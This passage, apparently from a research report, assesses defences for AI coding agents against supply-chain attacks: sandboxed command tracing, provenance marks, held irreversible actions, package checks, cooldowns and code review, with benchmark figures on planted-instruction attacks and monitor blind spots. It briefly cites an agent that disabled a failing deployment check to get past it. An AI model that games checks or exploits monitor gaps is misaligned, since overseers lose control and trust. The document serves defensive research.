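The speed of detection is unclear. Sharma dates the start of the incident to about 16:00 UTC and StepSecurity's confirmation to 17:00, but Esler and Unit 42 date the change of labels to 16:57. GitHub took the add-on offline at 14:00 the next day, so builds could keep leaking secrets for most of a day after the confirmation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reports 218 affected repositories, far fewer than the number that used the add-on.

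The narrower stages of the same campaign went unnoticed for longer. The attackers stole their first credential in December 2024. On 11 March they altered one label of another add-on, reviewdog/action-setup, for less than two hours, which gave them access to tj-actions. According to Unit 42, this tampering was discovered only on 16 March, when the researcher Adnan Khan traced the wide attack back to it. On 14 March, less than two hours before the wide attack, a build at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ran a version written for Coinbase, which learned of this from an outside researcher. Network monitoring works only if at least one affected machine has it, which was likely with 23,000 repositories exposed but a matter of luck with one target.

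Coding agents are harder to watch this way than build servers. A build job does much the same thing every time, and StepSecurity's documentation says the alert works only once a job's pattern of connections has become stable. An agent gets a different task each time and may have a good reason to visit a site it has never visited.

Restricting an agent's network access in advance is easier than watching each command as it runs. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex disables the network by default, and Claude Code's sandbox allows connections only to approved domains. These restrictions would have blocked many of the connections in the earlier attacks, but not all. The Shai-Hulud worm put stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, and most developers need access to GitHub. To judge a connection to an approved site, a monitor also needs a record of what the program read before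 connecting.

### Running a command before approving it

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, collects this information before deciding whether to allow a command. It works in five steps:

1. The agent proposes a shell command, and Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. Caper runs the command in that container with the network disabled. It traces the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or tries to connect somewhere.
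3. It condenses the trace into a short report of the command's effects.
4. A language model reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot, tells the agent why and asks it to find a safer way.

An allowed command therefore runs only once, and the effects that the model approved are the ones that remain.

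The third step is important because a raw trace is mostly noise. Caper first removes the shell's and tracer's own accesses. The report then lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and any reads of credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also links each output or connection to files that the same process had read earlier. In one test, an agent ran a script from the repository that was supposed to check dependencies. The trace was 165 KB, but the 3.4 KB report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact three outside addresses, and the model blocked it.

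Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that cause harm if an agent carries them out naively. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing approval and safety systems, and 19.7% with no approval. But the agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), mainly because it declined or paused more often.

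The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is closer to the supply chain cases because Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run, such as a script, a Makefile or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, while each of the six existing systems let at least 35.3% do so. Caper blocked only one of the 102 harmless versions.

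Wu and colleagues also varied what the approving model could see.

| Information given to the model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model that only predicted a tool's effects prevented at least as much harm as one that observed them, but it did so by blocking most of the harmless tools too. Observation mainly helped the model recognise which tools were safe, and its value depended on how capable the model was. When a weaker model approved the tools, a report of the observed effects cut its mistaken blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% but did not reduce harm.

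Caper's lead over the other systems is too large to be due to chance, even though each system ran each task only once. Wu and colleagues changed SABER's scoring rules to remove false positives, but Caper still came first under the original rules, with 9.0% against 16.0% for the next-best existing system.

The result for hidden harm is narrow, because all the dangerous tasks in YoloFS-Ext come from 13 small projects, and in every one the tool deletes or overwrites a file that it should have left alone. Comparing the workspace before and after is an especially good way to find such changes. The attacks in the earlier sections mostly stole credentials or altered a program. SABER includes leaks and outside connections, and Caper did well on both. Caper did worst where a task could destroy data, with harm in 14.3% of cases, slightly more than Claude Code's auto mode. Neither benchmark includes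 an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it.

Even a 1% rate of mistaken blocks could matter in daily use. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, but if only one proposed command in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one block in a hundred would be justified. The rate of mistaken blocks is probably lower for ordinary commands than for the twins, which look exactly like dangerous tasks. A mistaken block also does little harm if the agent just tries another way. But if a person had to review every block, they would soon learn to approve every blocked command.

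YoloFS, one of the systems in the comparison, shows why something outside the agent should decide what to allow, before a command takes effect. YoloFS lets each command run, shows the agent what changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than running with no approval, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the agent sending out credentials that could not be recalled.

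### Linking an effect to the agent

Caper runs each command separately, so it can trace an effect to the command that caused it. Tracing gets harder when a different program, started by someone else, later reads a file the agent wrote. The agent's log ends at the file write, and the other program's activity looks unrelated to the agent.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track an agent's indirect actions with marks that the Linux kernel passes between processes and files. They mark the agent's process at the start. Any process it launches inherits the mark, and so does any file that a marked process writes. An unmarked process that reads the file becomes marked too. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark. When a marked process ends, its parent also receives the mark, so tracking continues after a short-lived helper exits.

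In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An independent program on the same machine read the file long after the agent had finished. Langfuse, a tool that logs what AI applications report about themselves, had no record of the read because the second program did not report to it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two versions and two kinds of processor.

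Those 120 runs repeated one scripted scenario that Cui and colleagues designed to produce this chain. They show that the marks work as intended, but not how often the marks would mislead someone on a busy machine. The rules are designed to mark too much. In a repository where an agent has edited dozens of files, nearly every later build would read one of them and become marked. An investigator could then use the mark to see where an effect might have come from, but not to conclude that anything was wrong. Agent-Warden also doesn't record network connections or block anything.

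*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) is more concerned with false links between commands and processes. An agent may report that it ran a command, and the operating system may record that a process started, but neither record proves that the command started that process. If several agents run similar commands at once, matching commands to processes by time can attribute one agent's actions to another. ExecWeave therefore stores the agent's reports separately from the operating system's records. It can link a command to a process only if exactly one process fits within a short period, normally three seconds at most, and it labels the link as an inference.

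This caution fails when the record is incomplete. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave linked the command to the similar one. Such gaps are common in ExecWeave's portable version, which checks which processes are running only at intervals. It caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked twice a second. On Linux, ExecWeave can also trace system calls, which ties file and network activity to particular processes.

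There is little evidence for ExecWeave as a whole. Wong and Chen ran one real agent application, a group chat that made four requests to a small local model, to confirm that the parts worked together. They did not test whether ExecWeave helps people find out what an agent did. Its most useful contribution to monitoring may be the rule that uncertain links should stay marked as uncertain, since an investigator might otherwise take a line on a diagram as proof.

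### Holding back what cannot be undone

Sometimes a monitor can't tell whether an action is harmful until later. Suppose an agent following an online setup guide tries to add a Git hook, a script that runs at every commit. Many projects use such hooks, so refusing them all would obstruct normal work. But this one may steal a key at the next commit if the monitor allows it.

In *KAIROS* (2026), Hempel, Loose and colleagues run the agent in a small virtual machine with a monitor at its boundary. Every change to the project directory and every network request must pass through the monitor, whether it came from a tool call or from inside an install script. A written policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor releases what the policy clearly permits, blocks what it forbids and holds everything else for a later decision.

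While the monitor holds a file change, the agent works on a private copy that already includes the change. If the monitor holds an outgoing request, the agent gets a placeholder reply. But the monitor has to decide at once on a request to fetch a page, because the agent needs the real answer. A second language model or a person makes the final decision on held actions before they become irreversible. In the Git hook example, the agent makes a commit, the hook tries to send the key out, and the policy refuses the request. This attempt shows what the hook was for, so the second model discards the hook.

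Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to redirect an agent. Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have held, the agent completed 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as before. When an attacker rewrote its instructions over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. That attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, so a better-informed one might do better.

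Kairos disrupted longer tasks more. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without Kairos. Later steps often depended on something the monitor was still holding. This could be a serious problem for coding sessions, which can involve hundreds of steps.

These security results also come from simulated tools. AgentDojo imitates applications such as online banking, and its tools produce no real file operations or network requests for a virtual machine to intercept. Hempel and colleagues therefore used an adapter to pass each simulated call to Kairos, including the tool's name and arguments. They used the real virtual machine to measure speed. In a real deployment, Kairos would receive only file operations and network requests. The results are good evidence for delaying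 a decision, but nobody has yet shown how well Kairos would judge a real package installation.

If the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly, Kairos lets nothing leave the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, even when the agent is deliberately trying to cause harm. Its ability to recognise sensitive data is less reliable against such an agent, because the policy works by matching text and Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't disguise the data on purpose.

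### Code that runs later or somewhere else

A trace records only what happens in the traced run, so it can miss code that runs only under certain conditions, like the code in event-stream's malicious dependency. Caper reduces this problem within a session because it traces every command. If the condition is first met in the fifth test run, that run's report will show the effect. A larger gap is that Caper does not trace code that runs without the agent.

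The table shows what each system would probably record, judging by its published design.

| Behaviour | Caper | Agent-Warden | ExecWeave | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An install script reads a credential and tries to send it out | Both, before approval | The reading only | Both, if it traces system calls | The request, before it leaves |
| A background process continues after the install returns | Only until the trace ends | Yes, with the mark | Only while the recorder runs | Any attempt to cross the boundary during the session |
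| A person later runs a build step that the agent wrote, on the same machine | No | Yes, if the mark survives | No | No |
| A build server runs that step | No | No | No | No |

The last row matters most, because it describes what normally happens to an agent's work. Agent-Warden's marks don't survive a restart and may disappear when the machine runs short of memory. They also belong to one machine's copy of a file, so a copy pushed to GitHub doesn't have them. Kairos has to decide on everything it holds by the end of the task. If the agent never makes a commit during the session, the monitor has to decide on the Git hook without having seen it run.

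Monitoring therefore needs records that outlast the session. After the tj-actions attack, CISA told organisations to find every project that had used the add-on during a period of about three and a half days. Sharma advised StepSecurity's customers to search their past connections for the address that had triggered the alert. Anyone who had kept those records could check in minutes whether the malicious download had run. Trigger.dev had no such record, and it never found out which package had infected its engineer's machine.

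Git keeps the contents of every committed file, so investigators can usually recover a build step that a coding agent wrote months ago, provided that the commits identify the session they came from. They often lack a record of which files the build used, which programs it started and where it connected. Harden-Runner collects some of this information on build servers. An organisation that monitors only its agents' sessions will have a record of the edit but not of what the build did as a result.

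### Cost, privacy and coverage

Tracing itself can add little overhead. Agent-Warden slowed a test workload by between 0.2% and 3.5%. Kairos added about two milliseconds to each file operation and used 17.7% more tokens on ordinary tasks, because a second model sometimes had to decide. Caper's snapshots and tracing took about half a second per allowed command, while the approving model took about three seconds. Each SABER task cost $0.019 with Caper and $0.006 with no approval step, and most of the difference also came from the model.

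ExecWeave's portable version slowed commands far more than Agent-Warden did, making three test workloads between 62% and 409% slower. These workloads were unfavourable to ExecWeave because they were short and full of file operations and new processes, but installs and builds are often like that too. Agent-Warden was tested on different workloads, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

Privacy is a harder problem because recorded data can contain credentials, as Cursor's old agent traces did. Wong and Chen warn that ExecWeave's stored data may include source code, prompts and secrets. Caper avoids some of this by recording the type of each credential it detects, but never the value. The search for affected tj-actions builds required only times, job names and network addresses. It would make sense to keep those details for a long time and delete the full contents much sooner.

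Coverage depends on how many runs a monitor watches and how many of each run's effects it can see. OpenAI has published some information about which runs it monitors. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company uses its monitor across its standard internal deployments. In October, OpenAI described broader monitoring that includes training runs and evaluations of its most capable models.

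According to Tarre, the monitor reviews the agent's tool use and internal reasoning after a session ends. Neither necessarily includes a record of what an install script did, since a script can read a credential without printing anything. A company could review every session its agents run and still not know what their installs and builds did.

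## Install rules, rebuilds and code review applied to agents

An organisation that can't see everything an install or build does can still restrict what runs and check the result before anyone uses it. Supply chain defenders have practices for both. Most assume an attacker outside the project, who can publish a bad package or break into a server but can't edit the victim's own files. A coding agent can edit those files, so a practice may work well when an agent installs someone else's malicious package but fail when the agent wrote the harmful change itself.

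### Who approves an install script

npm 12 blocks dependency scripts until the project approves them. This works against an outside attacker because two parties have to act. The attacker puts a script in a package, and then somebody in the project has to add that package to the list of approvals.

An agent that can edit `package.json` can add a package and approve its install script in the same change. It could do this without a bad motive, because approving a skipped script may be the quickest way to repair a program. The agent in Anthropic's example similarly got past a failed deployment check by turning the check off.

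For global installs and one-off runs of a package, which have no project file, npm accepts permission from a command-line option or the user's own settings instead of the project's list. A rule that protected only `package.json` would miss both the option and the settings.

A team might tell the agent not to approve scripts, for example in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that organisations that write their standards there "have documented an intention". Enforcement has to come from the harness or from a system that the agent can't change. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found safety controls ranging from almost none to several layers. The same npm settings may therefore bind the agent in one product but not in another. A build server can avoid this by taking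 approvals only from a version of the approvals file that a person has accepted.

Blocking scripts by default works for agents only if the agent can't approve its own exceptions. Even then, the project's own scripts still run, so the rule protects against an agent that installs a malicious package but does little to stop one that writes a harmful script.

### Checking a package before it arrives

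Agents also have to choose the right package. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, warns that AI coding tools add dependencies faster than teams can review them. In July 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested how well agents check dependencies themselves. They gave agents projects whose setup instructions contained something a careful developer should refuse, such as a misspelt package name, an untrusted registry or a version with a known vulnerability. They asked the agents to set up the projects, without hinting at security.

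The test covered nine combinations of model and harness. Bagmar and Saraf counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything, because a warning afterwards is too late if the package has already run its code.

By this standard, the agents caught about nine in ten of the wrong names but only about a third of the wrong sources. They caught none of the vulnerable versions in 270 runs. Bagmar and Saraf suspect the models' training data explains the difference. Security advisories often discuss misspelt package names, whereas an extra registry is a routine setting that rarely signals an attack.

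The harness mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one of the source problems in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI with an identical project. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to Claude Code's pause for approval, which gave the model a chance to act on warning signs before the command ran. Copilot CLI, whose built-in instructions say more about security, did better on another source problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught there every time but always missed in Claude Code. A company therefore can't rely on tests of a model in one harness to judge how safely it installs packages in another.

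Better instructions helped, but only with the dangers they mentioned. Among three OpenAI models, a detailed warning about package names and sources raised detection of one source problem from 0% to 93% but didn't improve detection of vulnerable versions. An instruction to check versions raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it during an ordinary setup.

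A fixed check runs whether or not the model inspects the package itself. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one, about 400 lines long, that examines an install command before it runs. It compares the package's name, source and version with a set of rules and a database of known vulnerabilities, and blocks the command if it finds a problem. It caught 10 of the 11 problems it was meant to catch, and every agent had avoided the remaining one unaided. When Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and source rules on the 1,000 most-downloaded Python packages, the rules wrongly flagged five.

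These results show that such a check is feasible, but they probably overstate how well it would work against new attacks, because Bagmar and Saraf designed it around the same 11 problems. The check also reads only the command line of one Python installer, so it would miss packages installed any other way. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that a production version should examine the full set of packages about to be installed. This matters because most of those packages are not listed in the command.

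The check also has to run again whenever a version changes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) discusses skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and points out that a review at installation can't determine what a later run will download if the skill's author hasn't pinned the version. There may be nothing malicious to find during the review. Pinning and lockfiles solve this with almost no effort, provided that a change to the lockfile triggers a new check.

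### Versions recalled from memory

YUL, which Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026, applies a fixed check to a more ordinary weakness, outdated dependencies. A model learns version numbers from its training data, so it tends to produce ones that were current months or years ago. Sharma and colleagues call a declared dependency stale if it doesn't permit the newest stable release.

When the agent is about to write a manifest or run an install command that names a version, YUL looks up the newest release in the registry. If the declared version is stale or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the action and reports the problem to the agent. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt.

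Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a stale declaration in 29% of its runs (42 of 146) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39% (54 of 139). Both models wrote an outdated version label in every GitHub Actions run, which accounts for 30 of each model's stale runs. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. The agents rarely made this mistake when they added a dependency with a package manager's own command, because the command looks up the current release.

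YUL moved the agent to the newest release in 39 of Opus's 42 stale runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54. In the corrected GitHub Actions runs, it also replaced the version label with the identifier of one exact commit. An attacker can move a label, as happened with tj-actions, but can't change what a commit identifier refers to. A project already pinned to a safe commit would have avoided that attack, whether or not the commit was from the newest release.

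Two of the five failures came from a section of the manifest that YUL didn't read, and one from an older version that Opus had chosen for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek rejected the correction. In 11 runs, it suspected that YUL's message was a planted instruction, partly because the suggested versions were newer than any in its training data. Its harness, OpenCode, presented the message as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying YUL as the source. Claude Code labels such messages and tells the model to treat them as coming from the user, and Opus never objected.

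DeepSeek's suspicion was mistaken but understandable, because agents are supposed to distrust unexplained instructions in a tool's output. A check that corrects an agent must therefore send its corrections through a channel that the harness marks as trustworthy and that a package or repository can't imitate.

### The newest release or one that has waited

YUL and a cooldown conflict on the day a release comes out, because YUL rejects a pin on the previous version and a cooldown keeps the new one out. If the new release is malicious, YUL will block the safe version and recommend the harmful one. The cooldown, however, will leave the project exposed if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

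The case for updating dependencies immediately starts with the danger of old code. Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that systems with outdated dependencies are four times as likely to have security problems, though some of that difference may arise because teams that never update their dependencies probably neglect other things too. Sharma and colleagues also point out that an update bot detects a stale dependency only after a developer has pushed it to the repository, whereas an agent builds and runs code with that dependency straight away. Cooldowns then delay the bot's correction by several more days.

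AI is also making known flaws more dangerous. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to uncover large numbers of hidden flaws in quick succession and force organisations to update rapidly. According to Computer Weekly, the centre wants organisations to prepare to install updates faster, more often and at scale, including in their supply chains.

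Waiting before installing a new release can help because other people catch many malicious releases of popular packages within a day. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* defends a default wait of three days for its update bot, Dependabot. GitHub chose three days to outlast most such attacks without delaying updates longer than necessary. It acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant back door, a maintainer who turns hostile or a compromised build system.

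Before this default, projects that chose a delay usually chose a longer one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the configurations that set a general delay, 64% used seven days. Security-conscious projects therefore found seven days tolerable, but the study didn't measure whether it protected them better than three.

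The two rules conflict only over routine releases from the past few days, because GitHub's default doesn't delay security updates. Most of the versions YUL corrected were probably much older. In the tests, agents specified version 4 of one GitHub add-on when version 7 was available. A rule that required the newest release at least three days old would have corrected that too.

The best default for an agent therefore seems to be the newest release that has passed a short waiting period, unless an independent advisory confirms that a newer one fixes a vulnerability. Waiting carries especially little risk when the agent adds a package the project has never used, because the project has no vulnerable copy already in service. Willison (2026), who supports cooldowns, also recommends watching security advisories closely to deal with urgent fixes.

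Dependabot's delay applies only to pull requests that Dependabot opens, so it doesn't affect an agent that runs the install itself. Cooldown settings in the package manager do apply to an agent's installs, and Willison lists npm, pnpm, pip and several others that have them. As with script approvals, these settings help only if the agent can't change them to finish its task.

Registries could remove the conflict. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an upload queue, where the registry holds each new release for a time before distributing it. Even the newest release available to YUL would then have already waited. Scanners would have time to examine each release before any user installed it. The registry would still need a faster route for urgent fixes.

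### Rebuilding an agent's work

Rebuilding software on a separate machine and comparing the artefacts catches tampering during the build when the defender trusts the source but not the original machine. If an agent has written a harmful build step into the repository, however, the separate machine will run that step too, and the artefacts will match.

Rebuilding still solves a smaller problem, which is that a program may depend on changes the agent made to the workspace where it builds and tests. After hours of work, that workspace can contain files the agent never committed, packages left over from an abandoned attempt or a tool with altered settings. A reviewer who reads the repository won't know if the program depends on them. A project should therefore build what it ships from the committed source, on a machine that the agent can't change. This protects the project from accidents as well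 as deliberate tampering.

If a build is reproducible, comparing the two artefacts can also show that the agent's tests ran on something that didn't match the repository. Tanaka and colleagues cite a related method that checks for differences between a package's repository and its artefact on the registry. This method could expose an agent that used its publishing rights to release a package straight from its workspace.

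### What a provenance record could add

Build provenance also depends on the source being trustworthy. If an agent with legitimate access makes a harmful change, the provenance will still be valid, as it was for the malicious releases of TanStack and keyv.

A record attached to the change would be more useful than another statement about the artefact. It could include the model and harness, the instruction that started the session, the commands that ran, and the person or program that approved each command. It would also list the commits the session produced. Build provenance already identifies the source commit, so an investigator could trace a suspicious artefact to its commit and then to the session that wrote it.

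Such records would matter most when a problem was discovered later. Suppose a company learns that a web page its agents often read had contained planted instructions for a week. It could use the records to find every session that read the page, every change made in those sessions, and every release containing those changes. Without the records, it would have to search all of that week's code.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code can already export permission decisions, connections to other services and other events, and it gives every event from one instruction the same identifier. But few developers seem to keep such records. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

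A log of commands would also leave out indirect actions. Zhang and colleagues added predicted effects to the record before approval, which reduced missing effects from 10 to 3 across 17 workflows. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that compares lasting changes with what was approved and rejects mismatches. In tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected all 39 faulty combinations and accepted every clean run. The researchers had specified the approved outcome of each task in advance. The same comparison would be harder for a coding agent because a request to fix a bug rarely comes with a list of the files that should change.

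The harness or another system outside the agent's control should write and sign the record of where a change came from. If the agent writes it, the record is only the agent's own account. Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show whether the change is safe, so somebody still has to judge the code.

### A second person

Code review by a second person is the only common practice aimed directly at a suspect author. It assumes that the reviewer is independent, reads the change and can recognise harm. These assumptions can fail even among people. In XZ Utils, nobody objected to the test files that a trusted maintainer added.

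Developers are less likely to read code carefully when there is more of it. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agents' code.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't reliably review their agents' actions as carefully. In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The survey is self-reported and doesn't represent all developers,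 but it gives little reason to think that more warnings would lead to closer review.

It is more realistic to require separate review only for the files that decide what else will run. In the pull request studies, about one in ten merged agent changes affected how software was tested, packaged or deployed. Even with other build and dependency changes added, a reviewer would probably have far fewer changes to examine closely than if every change needed the same attention. The survey gives this some indirect support, since developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve changes to pipelines and production settings without scrutiny. Also, 65% wanted agents to stop and ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so developers are unlikely to object much to a pause for this review.

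The protected set should include pipeline and build files, manifests, lockfiles, script approvals, cooldown settings and the agent's standing instructions. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious pull request or the agent itself can alter those instructions and so influence every later session. The rule has to apply to every branch that can start a release, because the attackers in the Red Hat incident used temporary branches that the main branch's protection didn't cover.

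Files that people can't read need a different rule. The XZ and event-stream attackers both disguised code as test data, which a list of build files would not include. A reviewer can ask for the program that generated such a file, run it and compare its output with the file. If nobody can explain how the file was made, the project can refuse it.

The line that activated the XZ back door was never in the repository, so separate review of build files would have helped only if distributions had also required archives generated from the repository.

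A second model could help sort through changes, and 12% of the surveyed developers already relied on another AI tool for review. But the second model shouldn't make the final decision on protected files. OWASP warns that a malicious pull request can trick an automated reviewer into leaking secrets or changing the build pipeline.

Separate review doesn't cover ordinary source code, which can also cause indirect actions when a test or a user runs it. The harmful loader in `indexed-btree` was in a normal library function. For code like that, a project still depends on general review and watching what the program does.

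### Verdicts

| Practice | Assumption in supply chains | Verdict for coding agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block install scripts by default | Whoever supplies the script can't approve it | Carries over if the agent can't approve exceptions; leaves the project's own scripts running | npm's approval rules; Anthropic's example of a skipped check |
| Check packages before installation | A bad package has a suspicious name, source or version | Carries over well for packages; doesn't examine code the agent writes | 10 of 11 problems caught (Bagmar and Saraf) |
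| Require the newest release | Old flaws are a greater danger than a new release | Useful after a short wait, with an exception for confirmed security fixes | 93% and 96% of stale runs corrected (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Cooldown | Someone finds a malicious release during the wait | Carries over for dependencies if the agent's own installs obey it | Quick discovery of most attacks on popular packages; weak against dormant code |
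| Rebuild on a separate machine | The source is sound and the build is suspect | Helps against a tampered build or workspace; little help against harmful source | SolarWinds for the first, event-stream for the second |
| Build provenance | The official source is trustworthy | Little help against an author with legitimate access; a record of each change would make investigation easier | Valid provenance on malicious TanStack and keyv releases |
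| Second person reviews everything | The reviewer is independent and has time to read | Weak at the volume agents produce | XZ Utils; 69% say line-by-line review can't keep up (Wu, Wermke and colleagues) |
| Separate review of build, pipeline and dependency files | There are few enough changes to read closely | Promising, but without a direct test on harmful agent changes | Deployment files in about one in ten merged agent changes; closer approval by developers who inspect changed lines |
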